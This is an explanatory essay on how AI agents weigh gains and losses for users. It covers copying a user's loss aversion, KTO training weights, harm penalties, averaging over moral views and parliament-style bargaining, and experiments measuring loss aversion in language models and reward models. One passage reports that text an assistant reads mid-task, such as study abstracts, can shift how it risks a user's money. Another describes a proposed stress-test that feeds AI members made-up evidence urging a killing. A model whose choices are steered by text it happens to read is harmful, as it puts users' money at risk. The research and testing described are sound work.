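In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two ways to think about an AI agent that takes risks for someone. If the agent is a proxy for the user, it should have the user's attitude to risk. If it is an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set its attitude to risk, or at least limit it, to get good results. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both are sure of a table at the mediocre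 restaurant and think they have a 50% chance of one at the new restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. An assistant with Nate's attitude to risk would make a choice Kate didn't want, even if it had her tastes and the probabilities right.

Copying the user's weight requires the least knowledge, because the designers need to know how she chooses but not why. It makes sense when she bears most of the consequences and the designers have measured her λ on similar choices.

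Copying a user's weight also means copying her boldness. A user with a λ of 0.5 would accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing $10, which costs her $2 on average. About half of the American adults in Chapman and colleagues' surveys had a λ below 1. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents calibrated to reckless users could be a serious threat to other people, and that it may be unclear whom to hold responsible. Some designers will want to copy a user's caution but override her boldness. That may be a good policy, but it needs a justification other than respect for her attitude.

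An assistant that copies a user's λ must also decide whether to apply it to each choice or to the total over many choices. At a λ of 1.5, a toss that wins $6 or loses $5 scores −0.75, so 200 tosses score −150 if the assistant judges them one by one. But the whole series wins $100 on average and has about a 9% chance of losing money. If the user cares about the total and gives an overall loss 1.5 times the weight of an overall gain, the series is worth about $98 to her.

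The philosopher Johanna Thoma examines a larger version of this in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). An agent might act for one user, or for the developer or regulator responsible for every copy of it, and Thoma calls the question of whom it acts for the moral proxy problem. Suppose a million users each toss a separate coin once. Together they will almost certainly gain about $500,000, so the developer has no reason to be cautious, but about half of them will lose $5. According to the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute talk on the same work, with the same title, people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles, and expected utility theory doesn't identify which attitude to change.

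The two perspectives can also differ because the agents affect one another. Thoma uses the example of self-driving cars in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021). Someone designing all the cars can ask which driving styles are safest together, while someone choosing for one car has to take the other cars' behaviour as fixed.

For the coin tosses, the developer could avoid the conflict by pooling the winnings and paying every user about 50 cents, so nobody loses. But pooling works only if the risks are independent. A million trading agents that all bought the same share would win or lose together.

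### What Kahneman-Tversky Optimization weights

A designer who wants a language model to copy human loss aversion may come across Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method whose name suggests that it does this. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based KTO on prospect theory. KTO needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas direct preference optimisation needs pairs of answers to compare.

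Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and let p₀(y|x) be the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. KTO defines the reward of an answer as

r = log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the model's own answers. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the value of an answer is

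v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

The number β controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is λ_D − v for an answer labelled desirable and λ_U − v for one labelled undesirable. Training therefore makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. If λ_U is 2 and λ_D is 1, an undesirable answer has twice as much influence on the model as a desirable one at the same distance from the reference point.

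r is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. It doesn't measure how good an outcome is for anyone, so the weighting only resembles loss aversion. Suppose raters mark "take the $6-or-$5 toss" as desirable and "refuse it" as undesirable. With λ_U at 2, KTO trains the model especially hard not to recommend refusing, so a "loss-averse" training method can produce a model with no loss aversion.

To copy the user's λ of 1.5, the developers should put it in the labels. For a bet with a $6 prize, they would label accepting as desirable when the possible loss is below $4 and undesirable when it is above $4. Both training weights could stay at 1.

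In practice, developers choose these weights for other reasons. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both to 1 by default and change them mainly when one kind of example is scarce. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, they recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. After adjusting for the number of examples, this gives desirable answers slightly more weight, the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest, however, that the reverse may work better for preventing toxic answers.

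In their tests, giving undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while the reverse cut it to 45.3. On school mathematics problems, the reverse setting lowered the score more. These results help a developer train a capable model, but they are not evidence about how bad losses are for people. KTO remains in use. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, applies it to make reasoning models more factual and cites its robustness when one label is much more common than the other.

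Unequal weights can still make a model more cautious indirectly. If most of the undesirable answers are reckless advice, a high λ_U will train the model strongly against recklessness. This caution depends on which answers the raters labelled undesirable, so a developer has to check the labels to predict it.

### Correcting the asymmetry

A designer who corrects the asymmetry gives the assistant a symmetric reward function and puts the 1.5 weight in the choice model. The assistant can then accept the $6-or-$5 toss for the user even though it predicts she would refuse it. To justify this, the designer needs evidence that the extra weight is a mistake by the user's own standards.

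An assistant corrected for loss aversion should still refuse some bets that make money on average. Suppose the user has $600 in savings, and someone offers her an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. If the value of money to her grows with its logarithm, a common assumption, taking the bet is as good for her as having $346 for certain, which is less than the $600 she already has. An assistant with a λ of 1 should refuse, because the bet could leave her with only $100 to live on. A designer who removes this ordinary caution along with the loss aversion has corrected too much.

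It is also controversial whether a rational person must ignore how widely a bet's outcomes vary. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, and the amounts are in units of value, so the logarithm can't explain a preference between them. Nearly everyone would treat the two bets differently. Defenders of expected utility reply that ignoring the spread follows from plausible axioms and gives better results in the long run. The long-run argument is strong for an assistant that makes hundreds of small bets, but much weaker for a bet that could ruin the user the first time.

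The main danger of correcting the weight is that the designers remove something the user really values, and the assistant's later experience may not reveal the mistake. If she complains whenever the assistant loses $5, a system that treats her extra weight on losses as a bias can attribute her complaints to the same bias. The designers should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would make them restore the weight. For instance, they could agree to restore it if, the day after, she rates her losses as 1.5 times as bad as equal wins, or if she repeatedly asks the assistant to stop taking the tosses.

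### Counting the asymmetry as welfare

The third response puts the weight in the measure of welfare. In its simplest form, the assistant maximises

happiness − w × suffering,

where both amounts are felt intensity multiplied by duration. Two facts would have to hold before the user's λ could justify this. Losing money would have to cause her suffering, and that suffering would have to count for more than equally intense happiness. Ratings of her feelings can test the first but not the second.

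The designers could also count intensity twice, as with the burn that counted 100 times as much as a meal. Suppose losing a $20 note feels twice as bad to her as finding one feels good, so they enter the find as +1 and the loss as −2. If they also set w at 2 because they have read that bad counts double, the loss becomes −4, and it takes four finds to offset one loss in the assistant's calculations.

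A score of −4 could still be right if the designers have a separate reason to give suffering extra weight. They can check for double counting by writing down what each number corrects for.

The same mistake is easier to miss when the weights enter at different stages. One team might train a reward model on human ratings that already count bad outcomes double, and another might then add a w of 2 as a safety margin. Neither team would see a −4 in its own part of the system.

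### Penalising harm

An assistant can also give bad outcomes extra weight only when its own action makes someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility (how good an outcome is for her), then

harm = the average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action),

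taken over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The assistant then maximises U − k × harm. Richens and colleagues call the penalty the agent's harm aversion and write it as λ, but k avoids confusion with loss aversion. If k is 0.5, the assistant needs 1.5 units of extra benefit to justify one extra unit of harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is 80% for both, so a system that scores only outcomes would rate them equally.

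But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. With k at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatments like the first.

A harm penalty can reproduce the user's loss aversion exactly. If the default is to refuse the $6-or-$5 toss, accepting it harms her by $5 half the time, so accepting scores 0.50 − 2.50k. With k at 0.5 that is −0.75, the same score as with a λ of 1.5. But if she has left a standing instruction to accept such tosses, the default is to accept. Accepting then causes no harm and scores 0.50, while refusing costs her a $6 win half the time and scores −3k, or −1.50, so the same penalty now favours the toss. Designers who use a harm penalty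 therefore have to defend their choice of default as carefully as their choice of k.

A harm penalty also differs from a general dislike of risk. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up to 20 times, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the average return scales the investment up by 20, turning a possible $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant with a strong enough harm penalty makes the $10 trade.

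Avoiding harm can require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model that predicts how much each dose of the drug aripiprazole reduces patients' symptoms. In this model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

The method does need a causal model, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died under treatment 2 would have lived without it. Penalising deaths under treatment 2 more heavily might work for a while. But Richens and colleagues prove that, for nearly any user who cares about outcomes, a system with a fixed scoring of actions and outcomes will, after some change in circumstances, choose an action even though another would cause less harm and be at least as good for the person on average. Retraining under the new circumstances doesn't help if the scoring stays the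 same. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur.

Harm penalties and w also favour different people. If the assistant must choose between sparing a stranger an hour of toothache and providing an equally intense hour at a concert, neither option does harm, because the assistant didn't cause the toothache. A harm penalty gives it no reason to prefer relieving the toothache, but a w of 2 does. However, a harm penalty could explain why nobody would press Rozin and Royzman's button, even if w were 1.

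Combining w with the penalty brings back the risk of double counting. Losing the $20 note feels like −2, and a w of 2 makes it −4. If the assistant caused the loss and k is 1, the penalty adds another −4. The loss then counts eight times as much as the find, although the designers know only that losing the note feels twice as bad as finding it feels good.

### Averaging over several weights

Designers who think suffering may deserve extra weight will rarely be sure how much. Suppose they assign a 50% probability that w is 1, 30% that it is 2 and 20% that it is 3. If they average these values, the result depends on the unit they use.

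| View | Probability | Value of relieving suffering if happiness counts 1 | Value of happiness if relieving suffering counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| w = 2 | 30% | 2 | 1/2 |
| w = 3 | 20% | 3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1.7 | about 0.72 |

With happiness as the unit, the weight on suffering, w, averages 1.7. With suffering as the unit, happiness averages about 0.72, so suffering counts about 1.4 times as much (1/0.72). If an assistant had to choose between sparing someone an hour of toothache and giving them an hour and a half of equally intense enjoyment at a concert, it would pay for the dentist using the first weight and the concert using the second.

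The table shows why. If happiness always counts 1, the stakes are higher under views with a high w, so those views have more influence on the average. If suffering always counts 1, the stakes are lower under those views, because they give happiness a smaller value. Each view still makes the same recommendations in either unit.

Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) gives an example in which even the sign of a life's average value depends on how the numbers are scaled. Jim has a fairly painless childhood but dies of cancer at 23, after months of suffering. On one view, his happiness counts as 10 and his suffering as −1. On another, his suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one, which we could write as 10 and −100 or as 0.1 and −1. If both views are equally likely, the average value of his life is −40.5 with the first pair of numbers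 and about +4 with the second.

Tomasik distinguishes this from uncertainty about facts. Suppose the designers are sure that w is 1 and know how enjoyable the concert is, but don't know whether the toothache is one, two or three times as intense. With the same probabilities as before, it is 1.7 times as intense on average, and they can safely use that number. If they instead know how intense the toothache is but are unsure about the concert, they should use the second calculation. In both cases, their evidence determines which unit to use. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* uses this distinction to defend a project comparing welfare across species, arguing that the project doesn't average across moral theories.

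Moral theories have no built-in common unit. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends averaging only where we can measure how strongly each view favours an option and compare those strengths. Sometimes the reason behind a view suggests a unit. Someone who gives suffering extra weight because it is especially bad may agree with everyone else about the value of happiness, which supports the happiness unit and a w of 1.7. Another person might reach the same ratio because they think pleasure is worth less than it seems. They agree with everyone else about suffering, which supports the suffering unit and a w of 1.4. Designers who don't know which of these they believe can't tell which average to use.

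One could instead give every view the same range, setting its worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If the worst is an hour of toothache and the best is an equally intense hour at a concert, the average w is 1.5. If the worst is ten times as intense as the best, the average falls to about 1.4. Tomasik doubts that this rule works in general, because the result depends on which outcomes count as possible.

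Extreme views make the problem much worse. If the designers are 99% sure that w is 1 but give a 1% chance to its being a million, the average is about 10,000 with happiness as the unit and 1.01 with suffering as the unit. With happiness as the unit, the view they consider only 1% likely would determine nearly every decision.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid the need for a common unit by imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. In this case, 50 delegates would favour a w of 1, 30 would favour a w of 2 and 20 would favour a w of 3. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

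Suppose the assistant faces two decisions between relieving an hour of toothache and providing a concert whose pleasure is as intense as the pain. The concert lasts 1.1 hours in the first decision and 1.9 hours in the second. The 50 delegates with a w of 1 prefer the concert both times, by 0.1 and 0.9. Those with a w of 2 prefer relieving the toothache both times, by 0.9 and 0.1, and those with a w of 3 prefer it by 1.9 and 1.1. Without a deal, an even lottery would settle each decision. All three groups do better by agreeing to relieve the toothache in the first case and provide the concert in the second, because each gets its way on the decision it cares more about. They can reach this agreement without comparing one group's units with another's.

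This approach also limits the influence of extreme views. A 1% chance that w is a million gets one delegate out of a hundred, however much that delegate cares. But the approach can make choices inconsistent. With three equally likely views and three options, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result also depends on how many decisions the delegates consider together. They could not have made the trade if they had voted on the two toothache decisions separately. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that considering every decision in a lifetime at once would solve this but be far too complicated to use.

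Dale and Saad propose a different kind of parliament, made up of actual AI systems. Its members would differ in design, training or instructions, and it could act only when most or all of them agreed. They suggest starting with three copies of a language model and training them to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. In one test, the members would read made-up evidence that we evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons that discredit the belief. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

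Newberry and Ord's parliament is meant to produce a compromise, while Dale and Saad's is meant to prevent a catastrophe when a persuasive argument misleads some of its members. Dale and Saad's version would be a poor way to set w for everyday choices. Suppose three members with weights of 1, 2 and 3 must all agree before spending money on the stranger. They would choose the dentist if the alternative were less than an hour of concert, and the concert if it lasted more than three hours. For any length in between, the stranger would get neither. Dale and Saad accept that their approach loses its appeal where inaction is dangerous, as in driving on a motorway, and that requiring everyone in a large parliament to agree could prevent almost any action.

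### Matching the response to the task

Dale and Saad suggest that the right target for an AI system may depend on whom it can affect. Fitting a personal assistant to its user's preferences may be fine if the assistant can significantly affect only her, but a system that could shape the whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. For systems in between, such as those acting for companies or democratic bodies, they suggest combining the preferences of the people with a stake in the decision.

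Copying is the best starting point for one person's financial agent, because she bears the results and loses little by refusing a small toss. The agent should also tell her how much her caution costs over a series of tosses and let her choose a rule for the whole series. If she says she wants the $100, the agent has her permission to correct the asymmetry. If she still prefers to refuse, the agent has better evidence that the weight reflects her values.

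A public body that allocates health funding can't copy anyone's λ in this way, because the people who gain and the people who lose are often different. It should measure pain and enjoyment directly, set w openly and report what would change under other values. If it would fund the same projects with w at 1.4 or 1.7, it doesn't need to settle which average is right. A harm penalty needs more care here, because it is meant to protect patients but can end up protecting whoever already has the money. Suppose the clinic that is currently funded prevents 100 hours of pain a year, and another could prevent 130 with the same money. With a k of 0.5 and the current budget as the default, moving the money scores 130 − 1.5 × 100 = −20, so the first clinic keeps it. If the default is to fund neither clinic, the second one gets the money.

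A system with wide power shouldn't run on a single w, given how much depends on the number and how little anyone knows about it. Bargaining between views is more suitable for decisions that people can later reverse. Irreversible decisions should require broad agreement among views and the consent of human overseers, who could veto decisions in some versions of Dale and Saad's proposal. That rule isn't neutral either, because any suffering the system could have relieved continues while it waits for agreement, and the delay is worst according to the views that give suffering the most weight.

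## Testing what a trained model has picked up

Designers who have chosen a weight still have to find out how the language model inside the assistant treats gains and losses, because its training text or its raters' comparisons could have left an asymmetry that nobody chose. They can test for one much as psychologists test people, although models also make some mistakes that people don't.

So far, the evidence doesn't suggest that models simply inherit human loss aversion. Most recent models choose between bets as if a dollar lost counted about as much as a dollar won, and when they rate outcomes one at a time, they tend to rate wins as more intense than losses. But the results depend on how researchers ask. Adding one paragraph to the prompt can raise a model's λ, the weight it gives losses relative to gains, from about 1.1 to 1.8.

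### What to ask

The designers need four kinds of answer, because a model can look symmetric in one and lopsided in another.

- Choices: whether the model prefers $0 or an even chance of winning $6 or losing a stated sum, with some losses below $6 and some above.
- Separate ratings: how good or bad it would feel to win or lose a sum, with each sum in a new conversation.
- Joint ratings: the same question about all the sums in one list, so that the model can compare them.
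- Predictions: how the user would rate each outcome, which the designers can check against her own ratings.

The designers should ask each question several times, since a model's answer can change from run to run. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked each question ten times and found that asking 50 times changed little. The designers should also swap the order of the options, and describe the outcome of each toss both as a win or loss and as a new account balance. If the developer has released the base model (the version before any fine-tuning), they should give it the same questions rewritten as sentences to complete.

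### Fitting λ to the choices

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, a series of coin tosses with different gains, G, and losses, L. They then fitted the formula

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_G G + b_L L)).

b_G measures how much each extra dollar of gain raises the model's tendency to accept a bet, and b_L, normally negative, measures how much each extra dollar of loss lowers it. The ratio −b_L/b_G is λ. The constant b₀ captures any tendency to refuse bets that doesn't depend on the amounts.

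The constant b₀ separates loss aversion from a general preference for inaction. If b_G is 1, b_L is −1 and b₀ is −2, the model accepts the toss to win $6 or lose $5 only about 27% of the time, even though its λ is 1. A designer who only counted refusals would wrongly call it loss averse.

Some sets of answers don't determine λ. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to act afraid, it refused every toss, and any large enough λ fits that result. Bets with only losses can't determine λ either, because λ multiplies both options and leaves their order unchanged. Ge and colleagues used bets with only gains or only losses, and for several models the standard formula gave a λ of 1,000, the highest value they allowed. They switched to a different formula for their main analysis.

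A model that calculates averages perfectly can also get a misleading λ. Given a $6 prize and losses in whole dollars, it accepts a possible loss of $5 but may refuse one of $6, since that toss is worth nothing on average. The midpoint method then gives it a λ of (6/5 + 6/6)/2, or 1.1. If it accepts the $6 loss and refuses $7, its λ is about 0.93. Neither figure is evidence of an asymmetry, because the model has only broken a tie. Marks and Vollberg don't interpret λ when their fitted formula predicts 98% or more of a model's choices. Designers can also add losses just under $6. A model with a λ of 1.05 should refuse to risk $5.80, while one with a λ of 1 should accept.

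### Models that lean towards "no"

AI researchers use the term "negative bias" for a tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, which is unrelated to bad outcomes. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested whether this tendency comes from the meaning of the answer or from the word "no" itself. The study gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same factual questions in two formats, one asking for "yes" or "no" and the other offering two statements to choose between.

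For each format, Song and colleagues subtracted a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" from its accuracy on those whose right answer was "no". If a model scored 90% on the "no" questions and 70% on the "yes" questions when it had to say the word, but 82% and 78% when it picked a statement, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 4, so most of it would have come from the format. The gap was smaller with statements in all four models. The lean towards "no" was strongest when a model didn't know the answer, and asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the lean worse.

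A designer who asks "Would you take this toss?" could easily mistake a model's habit of answering "no" for loss aversion. One check is to also ask "Would you turn this toss down?" If the model answers "no" to both, its answers don't show whether it is loss averse. A better check is to label the toss and the $0 as options A and B, and to swap the labels half the time.

### Ratings and choices in ten models

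Marks and Vollberg ran most of these tests on nine post-trained (fine-tuned) models and tested one base model separately. They used sums from £0.20 to £12, as Charpentier and colleagues had with people. The models rated how each win or loss would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy, and chose between gambles and sure amounts. Each model did the task as 30 simulated participants, who saw different selections of bets.

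When rating each sum separately, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers rated the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. It rated small wins as roughly four times as intense as small losses. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses as more intense below about £2 and gains as more intense above that.

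Ratings also changed less with the amount than the human volunteers' ratings did. In the formula β × amount^ρ, the exponent ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with averages of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the volunteers. GPT-4o mini's fitted curve gives winning 20 pence a rating of about 46 out of 50. Hardly anyone is that pleased to win 20 pence, so an assistant should not use separate ratings like these to estimate its user's feelings.

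Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano also rated the sums with their earlier ratings in view, and then rated them all together in one list. The table gives the ratings that their fitted curves imply.

| Model | How it rated the sums | Win £1 | Lose £1 | Win £10 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Separately | 18 | −15 | 29 | −23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | With earlier ratings in view | 11 | −13 | 40 | −42 |
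| Kimi K2.5 | Jointly | 5 | −6 | 42 | −44 |
| GPT-5 nano | Separately | 27 | −23 | 39 | −34 |
| GPT-5 nano | With earlier ratings in view | 21 | −16 | 46 | −46 |
| GPT-5 nano | Jointly | 2 | −2 | 15 | −15 |

Joint rating made the ratings nearly proportional to the money and largely removed the advantage of gains over losses. For Kimi K2.5, it produced a slight tilt towards losses. Both models gave similar results when Marks and Vollberg replaced the gambles with rises and falls in a share price, except that joint rating then left no significant asymmetry in either.

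The joint ratings are poor evidence of how the models actually estimate feelings. In the gambling task, 25 of GPT-5 nano's 30 simulated participants gave symmetric ratings because they just repeated the amounts, rating a £12 win at +12 and a £12 loss at −12.

In the models' choices, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, but both extremes are doubtful. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest value, but it took only 32% of the gambles that were better than the sure option on average and 23% of those that were worse, and no formula based on money fitted its choices well. GPT-4o mini had the lowest, and it took more than half of the gambles that were worse on average. The other seven models had values between 1.03 and 1.19, and the fitted curve for each predicts that it would take a coin toss that wins £6 or loses £5.

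A model's ratings were also a poor guide to its choices. Marks and Vollberg found that each model's own ratings did not reliably predict its gambles better than the amounts of money did. Kimi K2.5 came closest to an exception when its earlier ratings were in view, but a separate money-based formula for each simulated participant predicted those choices even better. Designers who want to know how the assistant will respond to a bet therefore have to test its choices.

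### Whose feelings the ratings describe

Marks and Vollberg told each model that it was a participant in a study and asked how *it* would feel. They don't claim that the models feel anything, and they leave open whether the ratings would change if a model had to report a user's feelings, which is what an assistant needs to do. An assistant might rate a £5 win at +40 and a £5 loss at −30 when asked about itself, and still predict correctly that the user would rate them +25 and −25.

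To check this, the designers can ask the user to rate 20 wins and losses after they happen, then give the model ten of her ratings and have it predict the other ten. If the model consistently predicts milder reactions to losses than she reports, an assistant that relies on it will take risks that upset her more than predicted. The designers should also fit a simple curve to the same ten ratings, because the model is useful here only if it predicts the rest more accurately than the curve does.

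### What the base model adds

Like most of the post-trained models, the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed this pattern in separate ratings. Its average fitted ratings were about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Post-training alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the asymmetry, for instance by rewarding cheerful answers. Marks and Vollberg suggest that ordinary language may be responsible, since positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages. A model that learned how outcomes feel from how people write about them could pick up that tilt even if it is absent from people's experience.

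This comparison is imperfect and includes only one base model. The model's provider withdrew it before the main experiment, so its data come from an earlier version of the task that didn't state the 50% chance of winning. The main experiment also had no post-trained version of the same model. The closest relative was Llama 3.1 70B, the only post-trained model that did not clearly favour gains. To measure what post-training does, designers need to ask the base and post-trained versions of one model the same questions.

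### Copying what people are said to do

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied whether an asymmetry can also come from text that a model reads just before it chooses. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the list of tosses with a $6 prize. With no added text, GPT-4o's average λ was 1.09. It was 1.79 after the model read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after it read Yechiam and Zeif's abstract, which reports almost none.

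| What GPT-4o read first | λ | Largest acceptable loss against a $6 win |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09 | $5.50 |
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.79 | $3.35 |
| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.04 | $5.77 |

So an assistant built on GPT-4o might usually accept the user's toss to win $6 or lose $5, but refuse it after reading about a meta-analysis. The 1.09 is weak evidence of loss aversion, because a model that accepts every favourable toss and refuses the even one would get almost exactly the same figure.

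Full papers had a smaller effect than abstracts, with λ at 1.52 after the strongest report and 1.08 after the weakest. Qwen 2.5's λ changed in the same direction but less, from 1.05 after the weakest abstract to 1.17 after the strongest.

Yechiam and Tarabeih's other experiments make it hard to believe that GPT-4o had learned something about human values from the abstracts and adjusted to it. The researchers told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one version, people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which shows that they preferred Tenits. In another, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally would. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly in both versions. Every GPT-4o response to the second version included the claim that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

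A value-learning system has to check which preferences would make a choice likely. For example, choosing 12 over 11 is not evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models copied the choice without making this check.

The amount of evidence also made little difference to the models' λ. In another experiment, the models read about an invented study in which about 60% of people refused the $6-or-$5 toss. A split like that could easily be chance among 43 people, but not among 10,583. Yet Qwen 2.5's average λ was 1.74 for both sizes, and GPT-4o's was 1.22 for the small study and 1.26 for the large one. When the invented people leaned towards gains instead, Qwen's λ fell to about 0.93 and GPT-4o's to 1.07.

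Both abstracts came with an instruction to answer using only the information provided, but the test with no abstract did not. GPT-4o may have taken this as a request to choose as the people in the study had chosen. Comparing the two results with abstracts, 1.79 and 1.04, is therefore fairer than comparing either with 1.09. Even if GPT-4o did read the instruction that way, it was following a description of behaviour. The abstracts contained nothing about what would be good for the person whose money was at stake, and they presented loss aversion as a bias.

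This matters for any assistant that reads web pages or messages while it works. The designers should repeat the choice test after giving the model articles about cautious investors, reckless investors and gardening, without telling it to rely on them. If λ changes, how heavily the assistant weighs losses of its user's money depends on what it happens to have read. Showing the model all the bets at once may reduce this effect. In a follow-up experiment where GPT-4o answered for all the tosses together, the described behaviour affected only the even toss, where copying it costs nothing on average.

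### Whether the results apply to newer models

Loss aversion can differ greatly between versions of a model. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people on a gambling task. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than the people, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse as they were. GPT-4.1 gave losses slightly less weight than gains, the opposite of what a designer would have expected from the GPT-3.5 result.

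Training in mathematical reasoning seems to make a large difference to how models respond to gains and losses. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and found two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. They were hardly affected by the order of the options or by the switch from gains to losses. Conversational models were much more sensitive to both, and more sensitive than the 360 people who answered the same questions. The Qwen3 model that Tak and colleagues tested, which also reasons before it answers, showed little loss aversion in its normal state.

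In the open models whose training stages Ge and colleagues could compare, neither training on human preferences nor later reinforcement learning had a consistent effect on risky choices. They suspect that most of the difference between the groups comes from the earlier stage, when models learn from example answers. But they used only three basic pairs of bets, so designers still have reason to test the later stages while they follow up this lead.

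Stating the odds may also make models look more consistent than they would be in use. Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results, and the leading conversational models then chose very differently. As a rough proxy for loss aversion, they compared how consistently each model chose between losses with how consistently it chose between gains. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio rose from about 1.1 with stated odds to 4.8 with past results. For DeepSeek-Chat, it fell from 0.8 to almost zero. If an assistant learns about a toss from its user's account history, tests should also present the toss that way.

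All these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Marks and Vollberg collected their main data in June 2026 from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 are older still. If the trend among reasoning models has continued, newer ones probably have a λ close to 1 when the odds are stated. The designers should still test the exact version they plan to use, and again whenever its developer updates it.

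### Testing the reward model

The reward model used in training can have an asymmetry that a few betting questions to the finished assistant would not reveal. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

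In eight of the ten models, the difference between a good word and a very good one affected the score more than the difference between a bad word and a very bad one. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models clearly showed the reversal. The asymmetry depended on the question, so these models don't have a fixed bias towards good or bad.

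Christian and colleagues point out that reward models may be good at ranking excellent answers but poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one, because raters usually pick the better of two answers and not the worse. Designers who want an assistant to avoid disasters should therefore test separately how well the reward model ranks bad answers. They should test whole answers, because a low score for a single word can simply mean that the word makes no sense as a reply. One model, for example, gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

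Reward models can also exaggerate tendencies in the ratings they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across the features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's. In a sample of the training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Reward models trained on such data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon.

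None of these features concerns good and bad outcomes, so the study is only indirect evidence about loss aversion. But if raters slightly favour answers that warn about losses, a reward model could turn that into a strong preference. Designers can test this by writing two versions of the same financial advice, one dwelling on the possible loss, and comparing the reward model's preference with people's. If the reward model's preference is stronger, they can add training pairs in which the version that dwells on the loss is labelled as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their features and cut the average gap between models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0.

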